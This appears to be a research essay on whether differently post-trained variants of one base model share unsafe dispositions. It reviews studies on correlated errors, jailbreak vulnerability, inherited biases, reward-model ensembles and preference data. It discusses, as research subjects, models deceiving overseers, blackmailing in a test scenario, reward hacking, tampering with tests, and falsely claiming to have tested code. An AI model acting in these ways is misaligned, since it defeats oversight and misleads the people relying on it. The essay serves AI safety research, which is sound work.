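*Family* usually means a line of models from one developer. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found that errors were clearly more correlated within families. It estimated that the 17 models together were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes did. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), models guessed the coefficients of statistical models, and their errors were almost equally correlated within and between companies. That study used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, but it compared only 34 coefficients, and part of the correlation came from a feature of the task.

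| Study | What it compared | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 0.474 (same architecture) | 0.398 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Errors on questions about images | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Average error on each Fermi problem | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* | Errors in guessed coefficients | 0.986 | 0.957 to 0.970 |

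These studies use "family" for different relationships. The Hugging Face data include many fine-tuned versions of the same published weights. In the Fermi study, models from one family always differed in size or generation, so no two of them shared a base model. Its small and statistically insignificant family effect (p = 0.36) is therefore weak evidence about variants of one base model. It suggests only that sharing a developer, and whatever data and methods come with that, made little difference on this task.

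The choice of task and correlation measure can also hide an effect of model family. The true answers to the Fermi problems ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰, and every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. A few extreme questions therefore produced huge errors in the same direction for all the models. This raised the correlation for every pair so much that a shared family could add little to it. With methods less sensitive to extremes, the average correlation between models fell from 0.83 to about 0.65. No single question can have this much influence on the results of a multiple-choice test.

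Models in one family often differ in size, and in the Hugging Face regression, pairs of unequal size agreed less when wrong. The regression separated this effect from the effect of a shared developer, which a simple comparison of averages, like the one in the Fermi study, does not do. The Hugging Face data also contain 60,726 pairs, compared with 105 in the Fermi study, so they can reveal much smaller effects. But they are less precise than the number of pairs suggests, because each model appears in 348 of them.

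### From wrong answers to unsafe ones

All of these studies measure errors on questions with known answers, and such errors are only weak evidence about dispositions. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what the strategy needs, because it compares how models respond to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The researchers took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 different datasets with three random seeds for each. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, the researchers then correlated how often the two failed to refuse each prompt.

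| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Average correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but a separate pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the run | 0.779 |

Two models from one base were vulnerable to almost exactly the same prompts. Pretraining a new base on the same data lowered the correlation much more than also changing the data did. Some of the agreement in every row is because certain jailbreaks work on nearly all models and nearly all models easily refuse certain requests. When Chang and colleagues removed those effects on a subset of the prompts, the gap in correlation between models that share a base and models that share only pretraining data grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

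A separate base model would still have offered limited protection. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, another model trained from the same base failed 99% as often, and a model from a different pretraining run on the same data failed 93% as often. All 150 models had the same safety training, which may explain part of this similarity.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the seed, but this strategy relies on changing the post-training recipe, for which a change of seed is only the control. They repeated part of the study with different safety data and found nearly the same gap, but both models in each pair were trained on the new data. The result therefore doesn't show how far two siblings diverge when each learns from different data. The models were also tiny by current standards, and giving in to an attacker is a different failure from deceiving an overseer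 unprompted. A direct test would train several models from one base with different recipes and check whether the correlation between siblings falls well below the 0.984 that a change of seed produces.

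## What every variant inherits from the base model

How much variants of one base model can differ when trained with different recipes depends on how post-training changes the base model's existing behavior. For one common method, that change can be derived exactly.

### What reinforcement learning leaves alone

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model has a known optimum:

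π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. As before, r(x, y) is the reward model's score and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. The sign ∝ means the right-hand side needs rescaling so that the probabilities of all answers to x add up to 1.

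*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in full. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective, so r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_base(y|x)) must be equal for all answers. Solving for π gives the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

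Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows what training preserves:

π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x) = π_base(y₁|x)/π_base(y₂|x) · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β)

If two answers get the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the base model. Two variants of one base, trained with the same β, can therefore differ only because their rewards differ.

Suppose a user makes a risky request. The base model complies with probability 0.70, refuses with probability 0.29 and deceives the user with probability 0.01. Recipe 1 multiplies the weight of refusal by 4, recipe 2 multiplies the weight of compliance by 3, and neither changes the weight of deceit. If β is 0.1, these changes take only 0.14 and 0.11 points of extra reward, respectively.

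| Answer | Base model | After recipe 1 | After recipe 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply | 70% | 37% | 88% |
| Refuse | 29% | 62% | 12% |
| Deceive | 1% | 0.53% | 0.42% |

These two variants would look very different on a test of refusals, but their rates of deceit are almost the same. Deceit became rarer only because the other answers became more likely. Both variants also inherit their odds of deceit from the same π_base(y|x), so they will tend to deceive in the same situations, which is the pattern Eckhardt and Lee described for programs.

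The example assumes that the reward neither favors nor penalizes deceit. If the reward model cannot distinguish a deceptive answer from honest compliance, recipe 2 will triple the rates of both, raising deceit to 1.2%. Among answers that appear to comply, one in 71 will be deceptive, the same proportion as in the base model and the other variant. A reward model that detects deceit can nearly eliminate it: with β at 0.2, scoring deceit one point lower multiplies its odds by about 0.007. By this formula, different recipes can make variants differ only on failures that at least one reward model detects.

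*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* applies similar reasoning to what happens inside a model. Rewards generally depend on what a model does, not on its internal processing or written reasoning. If two patterns of thought lead to the same behaviour, which one ends up producing it may depend on how common each was at the start of training. For example, a model might act honestly because it has a stable tendency towards honesty or because it expects someone to check, and it would receive the same reward in both cases.

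### Where the formula breaks down

In most recipes, the penalty keeps the model close to a copy already trained on demonstrations, rather than to π_base. Two variants trained on different demonstrations therefore start reinforcement learning from different distributions, so they can differ in ways that their rewards don't explain.

Weak penalties also reduce the influence of the base. Korbak and colleagues show that without any penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely the base model was to give it. Suppose the base model gives one answer a million times less often than another. To become equally likely, the rare answer needs an advantage of 1.4 points of reward at β = 0.1, but only 0.014 points at β = 0.001. Developers have a reason to keep the penalty weak, since a strong one can limit what the model learns. In training on mathematics,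 *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that a larger β delayed collapse, the loss of variety that long reinforcement learning can cause, but substantially lowered accuracy.

Real training runs may not reach the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping training early. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that the usual penalty discourages answers the starting model rarely gives, but barely discourages a model from dropping answers the starting model often gives. In long runs, a model can therefore settle on a few of its original habits with little penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated a toy experiment with eight random base models, and the variety of outputs collapsed in all eight. Two variants that settled on different habits would be further apart than the formula predicts, though both sets of habits would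 come from the base.

Training departs from the formula in another way, which strengthens the base model's influence. It can reward only the answers a model produces during training. If the model rarely tries a good strategy but often tries a worse one, training can reinforce the worse one first, so that it displaces the better one. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic.

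Finally, the formula treats each prompt separately, but a model uses the same weights to answer every prompt. Rewarding a model for arithmetic can therefore change how it responds to requests for help with a crime, even though no such response was scored in training.

### Swapping the tuning data between two bases

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested inheritance with an experiment they call cross-tuning. They trained two open base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of the two models' instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. Tulu-2 consists of conversations, while Flan consists of single questions and answers from over 1,000 language tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve models.

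The researchers then measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The difference between the average answers gave a score from −1 to 1.

The researchers treated each model's scores as a list of numbers and checked whether the lists were more alike among models with the same base or among models tuned on the same dataset. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are perfectly separate, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

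| How the models are grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, 200 scores per bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

The base model predicted a model's biases better than the tuning data did, but neither predicted them well. With one score per bias, models with different bases were on average 12% further apart than models with the same base. For tuning data, the difference was 4%. Much of the remaining variation may be noise. Even when Itzhak and colleagues retrained each base on its original data and averaged over the three seeds, the scores correlated with those of the developers' own tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

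Some inherited biases were hard to see in the base model. On one test of belief bias, in which a conclusion's plausibility affects whether a model judges an argument valid, OLMo scored 0.04 before tuning and −0.32 after its developers tuned it. T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Most of the cross-tuned models, which were trained on the other model's data, kept the direction associated with their base. A developer who tested only the base models would have seen almost no bias in either and not known which way their variants would lean.

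The experiment probably overstates the base model's influence, because full training could have changed the models more. Itzhak and colleagues used adapter tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. As a check, they examined models that other people had fully tuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. These also grouped by base model, so the adapters can't be the whole explanation.

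OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining data. That matters little here, because variants of one base model share all three. The larger problem is that the models were small, the researchers' recipes had no reinforcement learning, and the study measured biases rather than goals. The result is therefore only indirect evidence that variants of a frontier model would inherit a disposition to deceive.

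### A difference in the base that tests can miss

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, varied only the last part of pretraining. They made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model that had been trained on 49 billion tokens (word fragments), then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a single source. One source was ordinary web text. Another was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. They then trained all six models on the same demonstrations, which included refusals of harmful requests.

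After the demonstrations, the branches were within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general capability. The researchers then gave the branches identical further training. One version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Two others used reinforcement learning on arithmetic, one on finding greatest common divisors and one on combining given numbers to reach a target. None of this training aimed to change refusals, but afterwards the models refused fewer harmful requests.

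| Further training | Refusal lost by the web branch | Refusal lost by the safety branch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on general preferences | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning, common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, target numbers | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

The two branches learned the arithmetic equally well, so the safety branch did not keep its refusals by learning less. The final window of pretraining had changed how the branches responded to later training, though the usual tests did not show this. Variants of one base model would all inherit the same hidden effect. A developer might test five variants after training them on demonstrations, find that all five refuse harmful requests, and then see the refusals weaken in all five during later training.

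The type of training still mattered. Replacing DPO with arithmetic reduced the loss of refusals by 14 to 18 points, and replacing web text with safety text reduced it by 8 to 11 points. This comparison is rough because Lu and colleagues designed the study to compare the branches and did not match the different kinds of training.

Safety text preserved more refusals when it came last. In a separate comparison, two branches were trained on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. On one set of unsafe prompts, the refusal rate fell by 35 points in the branch trained on the safety text last and by 51 points in the branch trained on it first. The retained refusals were not very selective. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' outputs were.

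It's unclear whether such a small window would matter in a frontier model. The safety text's advantage under DPO was 9.1 points when the window followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining. It fell to 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. The effect seems to depend on the window's share of pretraining, but the study did not test a window of 40 billion tokens, which would be 1% of 4 trillion. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) offers some support from a different kind of text, because pretraining models on writing about AI had effects that weakened during post-training but did not disappear.

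If the effect holds at scale, a developer could fork the model shortly before pretraining ends. In the earlier cost example, giving each of the five variants its own final 1% of pretraining would raise the total cost from 15 units to 15.4. The variants would still share almost everything, but they might not all respond to later training in the same way.

### Where the recipe outweighs the base

In other experiments, the post-training data mattered more than the base model. For *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues trained Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models on two instruction datasets and tracked the stances they took on topics such as immigration and abortion. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older OpenAI model, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, supported the position in question.

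The models adopted the stances in their tuning data. Tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Tuning it on Alpaca raised that probability by only 1 point but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 15. A Qwen model followed the same pattern, so on this measure models tuned on the same data resembled each other more than models built from the same base.

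This does not necessarily contradict the cross-tuning result. WildChat and Alpaca contain many answers that take a stance or decline to take one, and a model can copy these. Few instruction examples show how to resist anchoring, so the model may keep its base model's tendencies in that area. Bhatia and colleagues also found that a strong penalty in later reinforcement learning kept stances close to those learned from the demonstrations, while a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts, as the formula predicts.

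*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind in June 2026, gives evidence on more worrying behaviour in a much more capable base model. The researchers trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash several times using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on demonstrations. Each run used the same 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo 3 project but took its answers from a different source, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, or the original Olmo data.

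One test gave the models an opportunity for blackmail in a contrived scenario, and another measured how often they doubted that the year was 2026. Both behaviours appeared when the base learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and did not persist when it learned from the Olmo data. For the sources that the researchers could test directly, a model's scores were broadly correlated with those of the model that wrote its demonstrations. This is some of the best available evidence for the strategy's first premise, because one base produced models with different rates of blackmail after different post-training. The obvious gap is that the researchers did not then train these models with reinforcement learning.

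A recipe also seems more likely to change a behaviour if it demonstrates an alternative than if it only leaves out bad examples. Of the 10,000 prompts, 540 had led to role-playing answers. A model trained on Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest blackmailed, but a model trained on the reverse mix didn't. Removing the 540 prompts had almost no effect, and a model trained on Gemini's other answers still blackmailed. Two recipes that only leave out different bad examples may therefore produce similar variants.

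The base model did affect a third trait, how much negative emotion the models expressed when the researchers repeatedly told them they were wrong. Changing the source of the training answers hardly affected the ratings of the models' replies, but after training on the same Olmo data, the Gemini base expressed significantly more negative emotion than the Olmo base.

### Whether heavy reinforcement learning overrides the base

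The most direct evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning leaves much of a model's earlier behavior in place, even though it takes up a large part of the training of recent frontier models. The formula still implies that enough of it, with a weak enough penalty, could override almost anything in the base. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, also from 2026, compared the released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which had been through reinforcement learning, with versions of the same base models trained on demonstrations alone. The two kinds of model behaved very similarly on most of the tests, which covered alignment dilemmas, refusals, cheating on a programming task and responses to 50,000 real user prompts.

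Reinforcement learning seems to have changed these models' safety-related behaviour little. Google DeepMind warns against applying the finding to other developers' models or to future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. Another asked how much of the behaviour came from pretraining and how much from the demonstrations, which the comparison does not separate. Reinforcement learning could still matter indirectly, because if an earlier model wrote the demonstrations, they may pass on habits that model learned through its own reinforcement learning.

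Differences introduced early in post-training can also survive later stages. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) used DPO to make four open models safer at simulated tasks with tools, such as managing files or updating medical records. He then trained the same models to be more helpful. Compared with models trained only for helpfulness, they kept 84% of the safety gain. The penalty in the second stage favoured this outcome by tying each model to its safer version, but the result still suggests that variants with different early training could stay different after the same later helpfulness training.

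The case that reinforcement learning will eventually dominate is mostly theoretical. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will score well and acting on that. Other behaviours may each succeed at one kind of task, but reward-seeking can succeed at all of them. In the toy model, training on a sufficiently diverse set of tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it starts out very rare.

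If that happens in real models, overriding the base won't necessarily make variants more independent. A developer who trains every variant on the same large collection of coding and research tasks gives them all the same incentives. The variants might all lose a flaw they inherited from the base but become reward-seeking instead. Giving each variant different tasks might not prevent this, because in the toy model, a variant becomes reward-seeking whenever its tasks are diverse enough.

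Commenting on experiments with Anthropic's Haiku, the researcher Nathan Hu noted that demonstrations and reinforcement learning each reduced the model's reward hacking, its tendency to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. He took this small piece of evidence as support for the conjecture that a model's starting point matters less than its long-run incentives, especially in less capable models. But he also cited evidence from other work that capable models can keep their values during training. If so, small models may be a poor guide to what variants of a frontier model inherit, since a disposition that reinforcement learning removes from a small model could survive in every variant of a more capable one.

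## Varying the reward model and the preference data

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the most obvious way to get a different variant is to change the reward model that scores them. However, developers usually build the reward model from a language model too, often from the same base as the model it will train.

### How the base can enter twice

Developers build a reward model from a language model, usually one that can already follow instructions, by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score. Training on a preference pair raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the score of the other, so the two adjustments largely cancel for any feature the answers share, such as a flattering tone. How the reward model scores flattery then depends mostly on what the starting model learned in pretraining rather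 than on the preference data.

The base model can therefore affect a variant both through the starting probability of each answer and through the reward model's scores. Suppose raters have no preference between answers A and B, but the base model gives A twice as often. By the optimum formula, a reward model that scored both equally would leave the odds at 2 to 1. If the reward model instead scores A 0.1 points higher because of a bias inherited from the base, and β is 0.1, the odds rise to 5.4 to 1. Two variants whose reward models both come from this base could both reach these odds, however much their raters disagreed about other things.

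A developer could avoid this by building the reward model from a different base, but the trained model may then perform worse. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested a range of reward models in reinforcement learning and found that results dropped significantly when the reward model and the model in training started from different models. In its example, a reward model built on Llama Instruct trained a Tulu model, which is itself a post-trained Llama, so a difference in post-training alone may be enough to lower performance. Results also dropped when the reward model had learned from prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to swap in new preference data.

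### Words of agency and words of communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma. For 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", it ranked possible answers by the scores each reward model gave them. The answers came from a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into those about agency, meaning individual goals (success, skills, freedom), and those about communion, meaning relationships (love, friends, family).

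The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. The effect was medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) between 0.40 and 0.43. The difference is relative, since both groups had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

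One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom", so different preference data can't explain the split. Christian and colleagues found the same split before any post-training, in the probabilities that pretrained Gemma and Llama models gave to the words. They also compared the instruction-tuned versions in 21 pairings, with models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love" in all 21, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

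The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical settings and data. On 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. On samples of 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap shrank as the sample grew, and closing it seemed to take about 100,000 pairs. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the others even with that much data. A Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

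The result shows that a reward model can inherit something from its base model that its raters never put there, although a preference for love over freedom is harmless and one-word answers are very different from the conduct of an AI agent. The experiment also kept the data fixed and varied the base, which is the reverse of the strategy. The closest it came to testing the strategy was switching between two preference collections, which made little difference to the gap. But both were general-purpose collections that nobody had chosen to teach different values.

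### Changing the preference data

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, took instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models and trained each on two preference datasets with two algorithms, which gave eight combinations. The models then chose what a person would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, from options that included indirect phrases such as "not amazing". The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model put on being informative, on being kind and on how the speaker comes across.

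As expected, both models put more weight on being informative after training on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, than after training on Anthropic's data about helpfulness and harmlessness. But Qwen put more weight on informativeness than Llama with either dataset, and the two did not converge during training. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The runs made only one pass through the data, so longer runs might have moved the models further.

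Ordinary preference data may have a limited effect on values because the preferred and rejected answers usually express similar values. Bhatia and colleagues found this when they tracked models' stances through preference training, after the demonstration stage. Training on UltraFeedback with a reward model raised the probability of a supportive answer on immigration by 11 percentage points, while demonstrations had produced shifts of up to 38 points. DPO on the same data raised support by 2 points and opposition by 10. The choice of algorithm can therefore make two variants differ slightly even when their data are identical.

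When Bhatia and colleagues built synthetic pairs in which the two answers clearly differed in the values they expressed, preference training did reshape the models' stances. A developer who wants different variants should therefore look for pairs whose answers differ on the behaviour in question. Two large sets of ordinary ratings may look quite different and still teach nearly the same thing about that behaviour.

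### Reward hacking and groups of reward models

A model can reward hack by exploiting errors in its reward model. One proposed remedy is to score each answer with an ensemble of several reward models and combine the scores, for example by averaging them. As with a portfolio of variants, the hope is that the members will make different mistakes.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues ran the classic test in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five small language models that differed only in random seed, then made five reward models from each, again changing only the seed. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers a model produces when it is optimising for a high score. Given 16 candidate answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers as the best more than half the time. Reward models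 from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices.

This made ensembles from different pretraining runs more useful. On a summarisation task, the researchers chose the summary with the highest average score from many candidates and checked how often a larger reward model preferred it to an ordinary summary.

| What scored the summaries | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
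| Five reward models from one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five reward models from five pretraining runs | 90% |

Reward models built from one base model belong in the middle row. In this test, sharing a pretraining run removed more than half of the benefit of having five reward models.

Even the more diverse ensembles didn't prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained models against each of the five reward models separately as well as against the ensemble, so the experiment is also a small trial of the strategy, with one starting model and five different scorers. In the preference data for an assistant, about 8% of the answers were lists. After training, roughly half of the answers were lists for three of the five models and for the one trained on the ensemble. On the first summarisation task, summaries became much longer, doubling in length with the ensemble. When the reward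 was for factual accuracy, all five models learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less to get wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that this happens because reinforcement learning pushes a model towards answers unlike any that raters have judged, where the reward models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and every reward model kept giving higher scores to longer summaries, even beyond the length of any the raters had liked. The largest of the five reward models had only 3 billion parameters. All five were trained on the same preference data, and different data might have made them differ more.

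### What later work on ensembles adds

Much of the later work has reduced the computing power that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews methods that put several scoring parts on one shared network, and others that average the weights of several reward models into one. But a shared network gives the members more in common, which is a drawback if their errors are meant to differ.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain mathematically why ensembles fail in the way that the 2023 experiment found. Suppose each reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error *c* that all of them share and an error *u* of its own. If all these errors are independent, the average of J scores has an error variance of

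Var(c) + Var(u)/J

while the expected disagreement between the scores, measured as their variance around the average, is

((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Adding members shrinks only the second term of the first formula. The shared error *c* does not appear in the second formula, so the members can agree closely and all be wrong. No analysis of the scores alone could reveal the shared error. If every reward model overrates flattering answers by one point, the scores are the same as if flattering answers really were one point better. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality.

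In a test with small models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Under the usual assumption of equal variance, doubling the number of judges to eight would reduce the error variance of their average only from 67% to 61% of a single judge's. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because the researchers measured quality with another model, and Afrin and Shihab prove that noise in such a measure looks like an error all the judges share.

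A second test used school mathematics problems, where the correct answer is known. A very small model wrote 32 answers to each problem. The answer with the highest average score from five judges was correct on 10% of 120 test problems, while at least one of the 32 was correct on about 37%. Averaging five judges still beat using a single judge by 2.8 percentage points, and it overrated the chosen answers less. No more elaborate way of combining the scores reliably beat the plain average at picking correct answers.

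Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model on mathematics, with a reward based on how confidently four models judged its solutions correct. The judges were the Qwen model itself, a Llama, a Mistral and a model from Hugging Face. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average score from the judges kept rising. Errors common to all four judges could explain this, but so could a large error in only one or two of them, since the reward was an average.

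### Ratings from different social groups

The preference data also depend on who does the rating. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. A model without safety filters had written the answers in response to gender-related prompts. Raters of the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

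The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately on ratings from different groups. This makes it one of the few studies in which the variants of each starting model differ only in whose preferences they learned. GPT-4o mini scored the results, and the table gives the average differences across the seven models. The last three rows show the effect of technical choices. (GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores several answers to a prompt against each other.)

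| Comparison | Quality measured | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratings by liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
| Ratings by White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |
| Ratings by women instead of men | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Five-point instead of yes-or-no ratings | Toxicity | 0.044 lower |
| All ratings kept instead of a majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 lower |
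| DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 lower |

Replacing male raters with female ones changed toxicity by 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. This is about a seventh of the effect of standard tuning on toxicity ratings, which lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no tuning. The group effects may be small partly because people in the same group disagreed almost as much as people in general. Agreement about toxicity within each group was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

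The technical choices mostly had larger effects. The comparison with majority voting isn't entirely fair, though, because each answer had about three ratings and taking a majority vote also leaves fewer training examples.

The group differences did not spread to other behaviour. Models tuned on women's toxicity ratings were no more or less emotionally aware than those tuned on men's, and the groups whose models differed in emotional awareness did not differ in toxicity. Tuning on toxicity ratings did raise emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as tuning on emotional awareness ratings (0.083), but all the variants shared this effect. If this pattern holds for other behaviours, a developer cannot expect variants with different raters to differ in honesty unless the raters judge honesty differently.

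### Flaws that all raters miss

Training variants on different groups' preferences changes the reward only where the groups disagree. When all raters dislike something they can see, such as an insult, every variant learns to avoid it, which is good but adds no diversity. The main concern is flaws that no rater notices. Suppose a model says it has tested a piece of code when it hasn't, and the raters see only the answer. Liberal and conservative raters will both reward the claim if it makes the answer look more thorough, so the variants trained on their preferences will both make it more often.

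Varying what raters can detect would probably help more than varying their politics. One variant's raters might be programmers who run the code, and another's might be accountants who check every figure, so each group would miss different errors. Raters miss any deception that succeeds, though, and a capable model might deceive both groups in the same situations. None of the preference-data studies described here tested for that.

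### Shared tasks and automatic graders

Much of reinforcement learning uses a program instead of raters to check answers. Models can exploit flaws in these programs too, and *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) defines reward hacking broadly enough to include this. If a developer gives each variant its own reward model but trains them all on the same tasks with the same grading programs, the variants could still learn to exploit the same flaws.

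Suppose a coding task is so hard for a model that it can pass the tests only by tampering with them, which it initially does in 1% of attempts. The grader gives one point for passing, and each variant's reward model subtracts a penalty for tampering, 0.1 points for variant A and 0.4 for variant B. With β at 0.2, the optimum formula gives a tampering rate of 48% for A and 17% for B. The larger penalty leads to much less tampering, but both variants still tamper far more than the model did at the start, and on the same badly designed tasks.

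The experiment on polite speech offers weak evidence of this effect. In the four combinations that used reinforcement learning, Murthy and colleagues scored answers with the same reward model, regardless of the preference dataset. They measured the weight a model gives to appearing informative rather than kind, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all four combinations scored near 0.7. With DPO, which uses no separate reward model, the Qwen models scored almost 1 and the Llama models scored lower. The shared reward model may have made the four results similar, although the two algorithms also differ in other ways.

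A developer could also reward variants for differing from one another, but the variants could exploit this reward too. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* describes a similar problem with rewarding a single model for varied solutions, because variety was easier to achieve than correctness. Its method capped the bonus and gave it only for correct solutions. This works when the grader can tell which solutions are correct, but a grader that accepts solutions that tamper with the tests will give the bonus for varied ways of cheating.

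Giving each variant different tasks and graders would address the common cause more directly, but building and checking each set would add to the cost. Graders written by the same team may well also have the same loopholes, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had some of the same faults.

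## Varying the principles document

Rewriting the principles document is cheaper than collecting new ratings or building new graders, because a model produces most of the training data from the text. That model may be the one in training, which starts from the same base model as the other variants, or a second model that produces the data for all of them. In both cases, the training data has a common source even when the variants' documents are very different.

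### How a document becomes behaviour

The first step is to draft the principles, which can vary in form and level of detail. Anthropic phrased its 2023 principles as instructions for choosing between two answers. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) instead uses about ten first-person statements per character, for a model to act out directly. *C3AI* (2025) cites a finding that a few general principles about the good of humanity are enough to produce a relatively harmless assistant, while specific principles give finer control.

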